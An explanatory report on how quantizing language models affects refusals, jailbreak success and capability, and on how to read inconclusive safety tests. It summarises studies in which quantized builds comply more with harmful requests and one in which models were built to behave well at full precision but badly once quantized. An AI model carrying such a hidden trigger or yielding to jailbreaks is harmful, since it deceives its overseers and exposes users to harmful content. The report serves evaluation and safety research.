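# Judging the safety and capability effects of model quantization when tests are inconclusive

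## What does quantization change in a model, and when is a test of it inconclusive?

Quantization means storing the numbers inside a trained neural network with fewer bits, so that the network needs less memory and usually runs faster. A language model has billions of these numbers, called weights, and developers usually distribute them at 16 bits each. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, takes up 326 gigabytes at 16 bits. In its experiments, a 3-bit copy of OPT-175B, a model of the same size, took up about 63 gigabytes and ran on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, while the 16-bit version needed five.

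The quantized copy is a slightly different model, though, so safety test results from the 16-bit version may not apply to it. An organisation that wants to use the copy can test it again, but the test often finds a small difference that could be due to chance, and it is hard to know what to conclude from that.

In this report, the *original* is the model at the precision its developer first evaluated, usually 16 bits per weight. A *build* is one quantized copy, made with one method and one set of settings. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts a model into use, whether or not it developed or quantized the model. A *shift* is the difference in a rate, such as the refusal rate, between a build and its original on the same prompts.

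### Rounding five weights

Four bits can encode sixteen values, for instance the integers from −8 to 7. To fit a group of weights into this range, a program sets one scale factor for the group, divides each weight by it and rounds to the nearest integer. In the example below, the scale is 0.1, which puts the largest weight on 7. The file then stores five integers and one scale, and at run time the program multiplies each integer by the scale to get an approximate weight.

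| Original weight | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.23 | −2 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.38 | 4 | 0.40 | +0.02 |
| −0.52 | −5 | −0.50 | +0.02 |

Each error here is at most half the scale, or 0.05. But the scale must be large enough to cover the largest weight in the group. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0, and three of the other four weights would round to zero. Practical formats therefore split the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. Using more bits also reduces the error. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation, in which the variance of the error is one-twelfth of the square of the step between levels. One extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter.

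### What the format labels mean

Besides the weights, engineers can round the activations, the intermediate results that the network computes afresh for every text. They can also round the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. The rounding errors in the weights are the same for every prompt, while those in the activations and cache depend on the text. Activations are also harder to round because some are up to 100 times larger than the average, which creates the same problem as the 7.0 weight (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025, *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*).

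| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W4A16 | 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations |
| W8A8 | 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations, as integers or as floating-point numbers |
| FP8 | 8-bit floating point, whose levels lie closer together near zero |
| MXFP4 | 4-bit floating point; each block of 32 values shares one 8-bit scale, which makes 4.25 bits per value |
| Q4_K_M | A llama.cpp format: about 4 bits (Q4), nested blocks (K), medium size among its variants (M) |

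A quantization label doesn't fully specify a model's weights. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, compares MXFP4 with NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, which uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale. Two files can store identical 4-bit values and still decode to different weights. The label W4A16 also doesn't specify how the builder chose the rounded values, which can matter more than the number of bits.

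### How the methods choose the rounded values

Round-to-nearest, the method used in the worked example, rounds each weight separately to the closest level. It is quick and needs no data, but it loses accuracy at 4 bits.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to offset the accumulated error in the layer's output. Frantar and colleagues report its effect on the perplexity of OPT-175B, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The original model's perplexity was 8.34, and quantizing it to 4 bits raised this to 8.37 with GPTQ and 10.54 with round-to-nearest.

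*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a weight's rounding error affects the output in proportion to the activation the weight multiplies. The weight 0.04 above rounds to zero, so if it multiplies an activation of 10, the output loses 0.4. AWQ scales up weights that multiply large activations before rounding them, and scales the activations down by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the weight becomes 0.08 and rounds to 0.1, the activation becomes 5, and the error shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1.

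GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its older quantization types round weights in blocks of 32, and each block has a scale and sometimes an offset. The K types divide each super-block of 256 weights into smaller blocks, each with its own scale and minimum, which are often stored at low precision too.

GPTQ and AWQ need calibration data, a small sample of text that engineers run through the model to measure its activations. Frantar and colleagues used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens from a web crawl. Kurtić and colleagues found random tokens good enough for an 8-bit integer build of the smallest Llama 3.1 model, but at 4 bits random tokens reduced accuracy, so they switched to a real dataset. The choice of data could plausibly matter for safety, because both methods keep the build close to the original on the calibration text, and a web crawl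 probably contains few exchanges in which an assistant declines a request. A build could match the original less closely on refusals than on web text, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the difference. Frantar and colleagues called for a study of effects beyond perplexity, particularly on bias.

All these methods round a model after it has been trained. Quantization-aware training instead keeps the rounding in place while training continues, so that the weights can adapt to it, but this takes much more computing. In *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023), Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues converted the weights and activations of MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, directly to MXFP4, and its accuracy fell from 72.14% to 0.25%. A few rounds of further training with the rounding in place brought it back to 65.41%. Some language models are trained this way before release,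 so the 4-bit version is the original. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company did the later stages of training with most of the weights already in MXFP4.

### How a rounding error becomes a different reply

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and, under greedy decoding (a common setting for tests), picks the one with the highest score. That token becomes part of the input for the next step. A tiny rounding error can change which token is picked when the top two are nearly tied, but not when one is far ahead. If a different token is picked, the rest of the reply continues from that token.

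Even switching between two 16-bit formats can change a model's output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models in both formats and got different text on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the task. With one small model, 59 of 100 replies to mathematics problems diverged. The median gap between the two highest token scores was about 0.00001 where replies diverged and 5.9 where they stayed the same.

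*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) tests a mildly quantized model, at 5.7 bits per weight, by feeding it the original model's replies and checking at each position whether it would have picked the same token. It would have picked a different token at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. If disagreements occurred independently at that rate, a 100-token reply would have about a 15% chance of containing none.

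A model can produce different text in two formats and still behave the same way. On a set of programming problems, one of the models that Du and colleagues tested produced identical text in the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but its programs had the same pass-or-fail result 97.6% of the time. On mathematics problems, however, 19% of the same model's answers changed between right and wrong.

Refusals seem to depend on the opening of a reply. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), rounding the cache to 4 bits turned 465 refusals by Qwen-2.5-7B into compliance, and all of those replies diverged from the original model's at the first token. Mistral-7B had 50 such cases, 74% of which diverged between the second and tenth tokens. These figures cover only replies that changed from refusal to compliance, so they don't show how often a model still refuses after an early divergence.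 Models that reason at length before answering are also vulnerable at other points. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found the largest differences between the quantized and original models at words such as "Wait" and "But", where a line of reasoning can branch.

### What the tests count

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to draw harmful content out of the model that succeed. These attempts often use prompts written to get around its training. One rate is not simply the reverse of the other, since a reply can fail to refuse and still contain nothing harmful. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had linguists sort replies into safe, unsafe, ambiguous and error (gibberish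 or repetition). In one 2-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B, errors rose from 0.69% to 6.28% of replies. Those replies would be classed as compliance if only refusals were counted, and as harmless if only unsafe replies were counted.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Evaluators have to report it alongside the refusal rate on harmful prompts, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on those prompts.

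*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic bias, the model's tendency to associate groups of people with stereotypes, from extrinsic bias, its unequal performance across groups on a task. Truthfulness tests check whether the model answers correctly when a false answer is tempting, or whether a supplied document supports its answers. Task accuracy is the share of problems in mathematics, coding or general knowledge that the model gets right.

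A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which of these it measures. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test in which models pick the safe answer. Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to Llama 3.1 8B and to a version of the same model with its refusal mechanism deliberately removed, and both averaged 73.9. But in free conversation, human raters judged 90.6% of the intact model's replies safe and 58.7% of the altered model's.

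### When a result is inconclusive

Every rate comes from a limited sample of prompts, and another sample would have given a somewhat different rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of its 95% intervals would contain the true rate. For example, *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports that a change in the decoding software altered 90 of 150 replies. That is a rate of 60.0%, with a 95% interval from 52.0% to 67.5%.

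The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the build and the original had the same true rate. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Because the calculation assumes there is no true difference, it does not measure how probable that assumption is. A p-value of 0.43 therefore does not mean there is a 43% chance that quantization did no harm.

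Suppose a deployer decides that a three-percentage-point drop in the refusal rate on harmful requests would matter. The table shows three invented results. For simplicity, the calculations treat the two models' replies as independent samples, though comparing them prompt by prompt would make better use of the same data.

| Prompts per model | Original refuses | Build refuses | Shift in points, with 95% interval | p-value |
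|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 94.0% | 92.0% | −2.0 (−7.0 to +3.0) | 0.43 |
| 2,000 | 94.0% | 92.0% | −2.0 (−3.6 to −0.4) | 0.01 |
| 20,000 | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | 0.40 |

The tests with 200 and 20,000 prompts both give non-significant results with nearly the same p-value, but they support different conclusions. With 20,000 prompts, the interval excludes any fall close to three points, which is good evidence that the build still refuses prompts of this kind about as often as it did before quantization. With 200 prompts, the interval includes both zero and a fall of seven points. A test is inconclusive when, as here, its interval includes both no change and a change that would matter. The 2,000-prompt test shows that refusals fell, but not whether they fell by as much as three points.

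After an inconclusive test, a deployer can make two kinds of mistake. False reassurance is accepting a build that has become less safe. If the true shift behind the 200-prompt test were −7 points, the build would fail to refuse seven more of every hundred harmful requests than the original. Unnecessary restriction is rejecting a build that is no worse, or adding filters it does not need. If the true shift were zero, rejecting the build would give up the savings with no gain in safety, and people without the hardware for the original would have to use a smaller model or none. Adding filters would block some harmless requests. Passing every build with a non-significant result avoids unnecessary restriction but does not protect against false reassurance. A rule that requires proof of no change prevents false reassurance, but it would never pass a build, because no finite number of prompts can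 provide that proof.

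## What have studies found about quantization and safety behaviour?

Published results on quantization and refusals are mixed. Some models refuse less after quantization, others refuse more, and two 4-bit builds of the same model can move in opposite directions. This matters because how a deployer should interpret an inconclusive test depends partly on what was likely before the test. If a test shows a small, non-significant fall in refusals, the literature is not consistent enough to suggest either that the fall is another case of a known problem or that it is chance.

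### Differences between models

The most reassuring large survey is *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026). Prasad and Pal tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, for a total of 161 configurations and about 322,000 replies. Six language models served as judges and labelled the replies. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit build's attack success rate was no higher than the original's. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest of the nine before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary quantization is usually neutral for safety.

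With about 2,000 replies per configuration, SmolLM3-3B's rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in seven of the nine models' rates is weaker evidence. If each model's rate were as likely to rise as to fall, seven or more of the nine would fall about 9% of the time. Some of the lower rates may also reflect over-refusal.

*Q-resafe* (2025), which also proposes a way to repair quantized models, reports much less reassuring results. It tested AWQ builds at a temperature of 0.95, as part of a search for sampling settings under which refusals fail. The attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 29.8% to 42.4% at 4 bits and 39.1% at 8 bits. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, it rose from 9.4% to 17.9% at 4 bits and 15.1% at 8 bits. The 8-bit figures are odd because four extra bits make the rounding step about sixteen times finer, yet the increases were still roughly 70% as large as at 4 bits.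 Some of the rise may therefore come from the sampling or the test set-up rather than the size of the rounding errors.

Al Hakim and colleagues also tested an AWQ build of Gemma-7B-Instruct on the English part of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts. The share of safe replies rose from 92.9% to 93.7% with AWQ and 93.4% with GPTQ. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ and 78.7% with GPTQ. The standard deviations were about 1.5 points for the original Gemma model and 3.3 for the original Llama model, so only Llama's drop with GPTQ was larger than one standard deviation, and not by much. Studies of Gemma-7B-Instruct with AWQ have therefore found both a near-doubling of successful attacks and no visible change.

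Results were already mixed in 2024. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) as observing that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness, compared with coarser compression. Kharinaev and colleagues report that Belkhiter and colleagues, also in 2024, found quantized models more resistant to complex jailbreaks, meaning prompts that try to get around a model's training. But some of the early results deserve little weight, because three of the six earlier studies that Kharinaev and colleagues reviewed used only multiple-choice questions, the format in which a model without its refusal mechanism scored as well as the intact one.

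### Differences between builds of one model

Kharinaev and colleagues compared several quantization methods on the same two models, using 1,067 English prompts chosen because a model was likely to decline them. A judge labelled the replies, and it agreed with human raters on 92% of them. The table shows the share of safe replies from the 4-bit builds and the change from the original model in percentage points.

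| Method | Llama 3.1 8B (original: 93.1%) | Mistral 7B (original: 84.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 89.5% (−3.6) | 83.1% (−1.7) |
| QUIK, which leaves the most influential values unrounded | 93.3% (+0.2) | 76.4% (−8.4) |
| QUIP#, which rounds weights in groups after mixing them | 84.4% (−8.6) | 79.5% (−5.3) |

QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. A deployer who tested QUIK only on Llama and then used it for every model would have made Mistral noticeably less safe. With this many prompts, differences of up to about three points could be due to chance, but the differences behind this reversal are much larger.

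A 2-bit build of Llama made with another method, AQLM, gave 89.0% safe replies, more than the 4-bit QUIP# build, so the number of bits alone did not determine which builds were safer. However, all four 2-bit builds in the study were less safe than their originals, by 4.0 to 14.7 points. Human raters found that 2-bit QUIP# raised Llama's share of unsafe replies from 7.4% to 13.5%, in addition to the rise in gibberish.

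*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with quantized builds of it on 300 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should decline. The original fulfilled 14.7% of them, an AWQ build 11.0% and a plain 4-bit integer build 19.0%. If the samples are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change from the original is roughly −9 to +2 points for the AWQ build and −2 to +10 points for the integer build, so either build could have the same rate as the original. But the two builds differ from each other by 8 points, with an interval from about 2 to 14, so at least one of them has probably changed, though this test can't show which.

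On DeceptionBench, which measures willingness to comply with deceptive requests, the rate rose from 42.7% to 53.7% in the plain 4-bit build and to 45.3% in the AWQ build. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization affects responses to subtle requests more than responses to flagrant ones. That is plausible, but the two sets of prompts being compared differ in too many other ways to establish it.

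A compliance rate can overstate the loss of refusals when many replies are incoherent. In their results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the fulfilment rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 56.7% to 77.6% in the plain 4-bit build, but a check for repeated phrases marked 42% of that build's replies as incoherent, up from 3% for the original. The judge was probably counting many unusable replies as compliance.

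### Two shifts in opposite directions

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on single builds, covering three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The main 4-bit builds used round-to-nearest quantization, with one scale for every 64 weights. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them.

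One test used 400 jailbreak prompts that had not been used in planning the study. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them and its 4-bit build with 34.8%, a fall of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). Only the original complied with 54 of the prompts, and only the 4-bit build complied with 13. The 4-bit build also complied less often on SORRY-Bench, by 5.0 points.

Kaya also tested harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The 4-bit build refused 15.2% of them, against 9.5% for the original, while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. Quantization seems to have made the model more sensitive to the style, not better at recognising harm. An evaluation that measured only compliance would have reported that quantization made the model safer. Kaya had not registered the comparison on jailbreak-styled harmless requests in advance, and its p-value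 of 0.017 is not corrected for the number of tests, so it is weaker evidence than the fall in compliance.

Qwen2.5-3B shifted in the opposite direction, under different conditions. Its shift on the jailbreak prompts was −2.3 points, which could be chance. But when a reply had already begun to comply with a harmful request, the 4-bit build continued into harmful content more often than the original, at 24.2% versus 18.0% according to the judge. Kaya read a sample of the replies and estimated a larger but much less certain rise of 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. This test measures how easily a refusal gives way and does not simulate ordinary use. Llama-3.2-3B showed no shift on it.

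The third model, Qwen3-4B, had looked 10 percentage points more compliant on a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The same build also refused fewer harmless requests written in jailbreak style (12.4% compared with 21.0%), which users would consider an improvement.

Kaya then made other builds of the two models that had shifted and ran each in the setting where the shift had appeared. Positive numbers are increases in harmful compliance over the original, in points.

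| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | (build failed) | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Shifts of up to 2.5 points in this table could be chance. AWQ reproduced the shift in only one of the two models, and MXFP4 reproduced it only in the other. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, and its slightly larger size doesn't explain this, because a round-to-nearest build of Qwen2.5-3B at 5.00 bits per weight still shifted by 4.1 points. Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) also gives some support for Q4_K_M. As Kaya summarises it, no Q4_K_M build changed refusal by more than 3 points, while builds of other kinds changed it by up to 57.

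### Does the size of the rounding error matter, or its pattern?

A shift like Llama-3.2-3B's may occur because the model becomes more cautious whenever something disturbs its weights this much, in which case any 4-bit build should have roughly the same effect. Or it may depend on which weights went up and which went down. Kaya distinguished between these explanations by making 16-bit models with artificial errors in their weights.

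The table shows the result of applying each of Kaya's changes to the rounding errors from the earlier five-weight example. It also gives the shifts measured in the real models, in the same settings as before.

| Error added to the original weights | On the five example weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | 0, +0.03, −0.04, +0.02, +0.02 | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +0.02, −0.04, +0.02, 0, +0.03 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
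| Random, three versions | −0.01, +0.04, +0.02, −0.03, −0.02 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Mirrored | 0, −0.03, +0.04, −0.02, −0.02 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | 0, +0.015, −0.02, +0.01, +0.01 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | 0, +0.06, −0.08, +0.04, +0.04 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

To check the method, the real quantization error was added to a 16-bit model. This reproduced both shifts almost exactly, so the shifts come from the changed weights and not from the software that runs 4-bit files.

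Shuffling reassigns the error values among the weights in each group of 64. The random versions replace the errors with noise of the same overall size. If error size were what mattered, all six models should have shifted about as far as the real build and in the same direction. Instead, their average shifts were +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B (interval −2.1 to +2.8) and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B (−4.0 to +1.8).

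The mirrored error changes the same weights by the same amounts as the real error, but in the opposite direction. A model that reacted to disturbance in general would shift the same way under both errors. Instead, both estimates changed sign. The estimates changed almost linearly as the error was scaled from the mirrored version through half and full size to double.

A simple approximation fits all of this. Suppose each weight has a sensitivity *g*, the amount by which compliance would change if that weight rose by one unit. For small errors *e*, the total shift is roughly the sum of *g* × *e* over all the weights. Reversing every error reverses the sum, and halving every error halves it. Shuffling the errors pairs them with other weights' sensitivities, so positive and negative products mostly cancel and leave a remainder that can have either sign. The size of the errors therefore affects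 the shift, but doesn't alone determine its direction or whether it is large.

The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Neither mirrored model differs significantly from its original, although each differs clearly from the real build. Llama may also have some general tendency towards caution, since its three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of the real shift does not reverse with the error. The sample is also small, with six artificial errors per model. One of the random versions made Llama 6.5 points more compliant, which suggests that two disturbances of equal size could make the same model's compliance differ by more than 15 points.

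Other work shows that people can exploit the pattern on purpose. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts quantization settings layer by layer to restore refusals in a 7-billion-parameter model that had lost them through further training. This takes within 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues, whose work Kaya cites, built models that behave well at full precision but badly once quantized.

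Nobody seems to have a reliable way to predict from the weights alone which builds' behaviour will shift. Kaya measured how far each build's activations moved along the direction that governs refusal. The real rounding error moved both models in the expected direction, but several builds with unchanged behaviour moved nearly as far. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, report more success in predicting the effects of rounding the key-value cache. In their account, whether refusals collapse depends on whether the channels that carry refusal overlap with the unusually large activations that a quantizer has to accommodate. It is unclear whether this helps predict the effects of rounding the weights.

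### Which replies change

It is easier to predict which individual decisions quantization will change than the overall direction of the change. A *flip* is a prompt on which the quantized build and the original receive different labels. As with single tokens, flips occur mostly where the original was already close to a different decision.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied this in 16 language models, in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. They looked at the gap between the score of the model's preferred option and that of the next best. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), they propose that quantization changes the gap roughly along a line:

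new gap ≈ *c* × old gap + *b*, with *c* usually below 1

A negative new gap means the decision has flipped. Shrinkage alone can't cause a flip, because a positive gap multiplied by a positive number stays positive. A flip requires the offset *b* or scatter around the line. With *c* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.4, for example, a gap of 5 becomes 3.6 and the decision stays the same, but a gap of 0.3 becomes −0.16 and the decision flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the same kind of line to its own small decision model and predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.3 points at every bit width.

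*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) instead describes the change as random noise added to the gap. If σ is the typical size of the noise, the chance of a flip is 50% when the gap is zero, 16% when it equals σ and about 2% when it equals 2σ. The paper tested reward models, which score other models' replies during training. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had a gap below 2σ. The formula was less accurate for language models acting as judges. For one 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted flips in 23.6% of cases, but they occurred in 37.6%.

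Both descriptions place flips where the original model was unsure, and *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports the same pattern in a larger model, a 27-billion-parameter decision model. The original gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 17.7% of questions, and those questions held 89% of the flips in a Q4_K_M build and 79% of those in an NVFP4 build. Among the 19,233 questions that the original answered with at least 90% confidence, Q4_K_M flipped 4 and NVFP4 flipped 28. The test covered decisions with fixed options and did not include refusals in free text.

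This could explain why SmolLM3-3B did so badly. A model that already fails fairly often probably makes many decisions close to the boundary, where small errors can change them. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found something similar in models that call software tools. At full precision, Gemma-4 invented plausible but non-existent tools 649 times and Qwen-3.6 did so 9 times, and quantization increased Gemma-4's existing tendency. In Kharinaev and colleagues' data, Mistral was less safe than Llama before quantization and lost more safety at 2 bits, but at 4 bits it lost less than Llama with two of the three methods. A high failure rate in the original model therefore suggests a greater risk of safety loss but doesn't reliably predict it.

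Narrow gaps also don't explain the direction of a shift. Replies close to the boundary can cross it either way, and the rate changes only if more cross in one direction than the other. Replies from Kaya's Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B received different labels from the original model's replies on 11.5% of the jailbreak prompts, but the rate did not change significantly.

### Which models the evidence covers

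Most of the models in these refusal tests have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most of the prompts are single requests in English. Long conversations, other languages and models that act through tools have been studied less. Kaya's tests limited replies to 128 tokens, although the shifts persisted in a smaller check with 384.

The main exception on size is *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, which tested eleven models from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. The bit width at which refusals began to collapse varied by four bits between model families, and its authors concluded that no bit width is safe for every model. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. However, the study rounded the KV cache, where errors depend on the text, so the results may not carry over to rounded weights.

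There seems to be no comparable published test of refusals in weight-quantized builds of the largest 2026 models. If larger models favour refusal over compliance by a wider margin, they should lose fewer refusals, but that is a guess. There is also little evidence on quantization-aware training, which trains a model with rounding in place. *Q-resafe* reports that one such method, LLM-QAT, reduced safety about as much as ordinary quantization did. But that model was quantized after its developer had trained it to refuse, so the result is weak evidence about a model like gpt-oss, whose original is already 4-bit and can shift only if someone quantizes it again.

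### What to expect before testing a build

The studies above include 21 shifts for 4-bit builds on open-ended harmful prompts, 13 towards less safe behaviour and 8 towards safer behaviour or more refusal. This count leaves out Prasad and Pal's models, Qwen3-1.7B's incoherent replies and the test with replies already begun. Prasad and Pal's nine models add two rises in attack success and seven cases with no rise, which makes the count 15 each way. The tally is crude because the tests measure different things, several builds come from the same original model, and many of the shifts could be chance. But it gives little reason to assume in advance that quantization will make a model more or less safe.

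Thirteen of the 21 shifts are smaller than five points. Of the eight larger ones, five are towards less safe behaviour, and the other three all come from Llama-3.2-3B. Large shifts are probably less common than this tally suggests, because researchers tend to look further into models whose scores moved. For an ordinary 4-bit build of a small chat model, it is reasonable to start by expecting a shift of less than five points in either direction, with perhaps a one-in-four chance of a larger one. The one-in-four figure is a judgement, not an estimate from a representative sample.

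A large shift in safety behaviour is less likely at 8 bits, although *Q-resafe* reports two. At 2 bits, some loss of safety is likely, along with more broken replies. A build deserves more suspicion if the original model already fails often. The quantization method should count for little, because the ranking of methods changes from model to model. Kaya reports that an audit by Kharinaev and colleagues covered 66 quantized variants and found no method that was consistently the safest.

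This expectation is too broad to justify accepting or rejecting a build without testing it. A small test may not narrow it much. The 200-prompt test in the earlier example had an interval from −7 to +3 points, and most of that range was already plausible before the test.

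## What does quantization do to capability, and can capability scores vouch for safety?

A deployer whose safety test is inconclusive often has firmer data on the build's capability, because accuracy tests cost little to run and developers publish many of the results. Most 8-bit and 4-bit builds keep nearly all their accuracy, but this doesn't show that they also keep their refusals. Two models with the same score can give different answers, and some builds have lost most of their refusals while their quality scores held steady.

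### Average accuracy by format

Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the three sizes of Llama 3.1, comparing the original models with versions quantized to three formats: 8-bit floating point for weights and activations (FP8), 8-bit integers for both (INT8), and 4-bit integer weights with 16-bit activations (INT4). The table gives average scores on two sets of general tests, on the programming test HumanEval, and on RULER, which tests retrieval and reasoning over texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

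| Model | Format | General tests, easier set | General tests, harder set | HumanEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Original | 74.1 | 27.6 | 67.3 | 82.8 |
| | FP8 | 73.6 | 27.9 | 67.3 | 82.8 |
| | INT8 | 74.3 | 28.0 | 67.1 | 82.8 |
| | INT4 | 73.1 | 26.5 | 67.1 | 81.1 |
| 70B | Original | 84.4 | 41.7 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| | FP8 | 84.2 | 41.7 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| | INT8 | 84.3 | 40.5 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
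| | INT4 | 84.0 | 40.6 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| 405B | Original | 86.8 | 48.7 | 86.8 | not run |
| | FP8 | 86.9 | 48.7 | 87.0 | not run |
| | INT8 | 86.2 | 47.9 | 86.9 | not run |
| | INT4 | 86.8 | 48.2 | 85.1 | not run |

FP8 is close to lossless here, since none of its scores in the table differs from the original model's by more than about half a point. Kurtić and colleagues report that INT8 loses 1–3% per task on average. INT4 did about as well as INT8, and its largest loss in the table is 1.7 points.

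These results depend on careful quantization. An earlier study found that an INT8 build of the 405B model scored 10 points below the FP8 build on the harder tests. With better settings, Kurtić and colleagues cut the gap to 0.7 points. The choice of test also affects which method looks better. AWQ beat GPTQ by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the general tests, but on chat and programming GPTQ won by 2.9 points for the 8B model and 0.8 for the 70B model.

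Scores close to chance are weak evidence of how much capability a build has kept. Scores on the harder set exclude what a model would get by guessing, and on its expert-level questions (GPQA) the 8B original scored 3.7 and the FP8 build 5.7. That is 154% of the original's score, but both models were barely better than chance.

### Code, memory and tool use

Results on small test sets vary much more. *Quantize with Confidence?* (Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo, 2026) applied six 4-bit methods to two programming models with 7 billion parameters each. On 53 Java tasks, the original Qwen2.5-Coder passed 45% and its quantized builds passed between 32% and 60%. GPTQ lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate by 13 points but raised CodeLlama's by 9.

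CodeLlama's fall from 25% to 8% with QuIP# was the only significant result among the 24 comparisons on the two Java tests. The non-significant results don't support Afrin and colleagues' conclusion that quantization largely preserved correctness task by task. For a pass rate to rise from 45% to 60%, the result must change on at least 8 of the 53 tasks, and a test this small could easily miss a real loss or gain. Their largest test, with 1,140 Python tasks, is more informative. QuIP# reduced CodeLlama's pass rate from 23% to 12% and Qwen2.5-Coder's from 41% to 32%, while the other five builds of Qwen2.5-Coder stayed within two points of the original.

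The same study used a program that inspects code without running it, which reported no security problems in code from any quantized build or original model. Because the count was zero for every model, even those that failed most of their tasks, it is weak evidence that quantization leaves code security unchanged.

An average score can also understate a loss that affects only one kind of task. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) gave three models short texts in which a person's attribute, such as their mood or occupation, changes repeatedly, and asked for the latest value. The 4-bit builds used NF4, a format provided by the bitsandbytes library.

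| Model | All tasks, original → 4-bit | Hard case, original → 4-bit | Hard-case answers lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% → 96.5% | 81.0% → 68.3% (64 values) | 40 / 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.6% → 72.4% | 44.0% → 37.4% (16 values) | 129 / 50 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.2% → 59.5% | 61.8% → 54.0% (8 values) | 54 / 15 |

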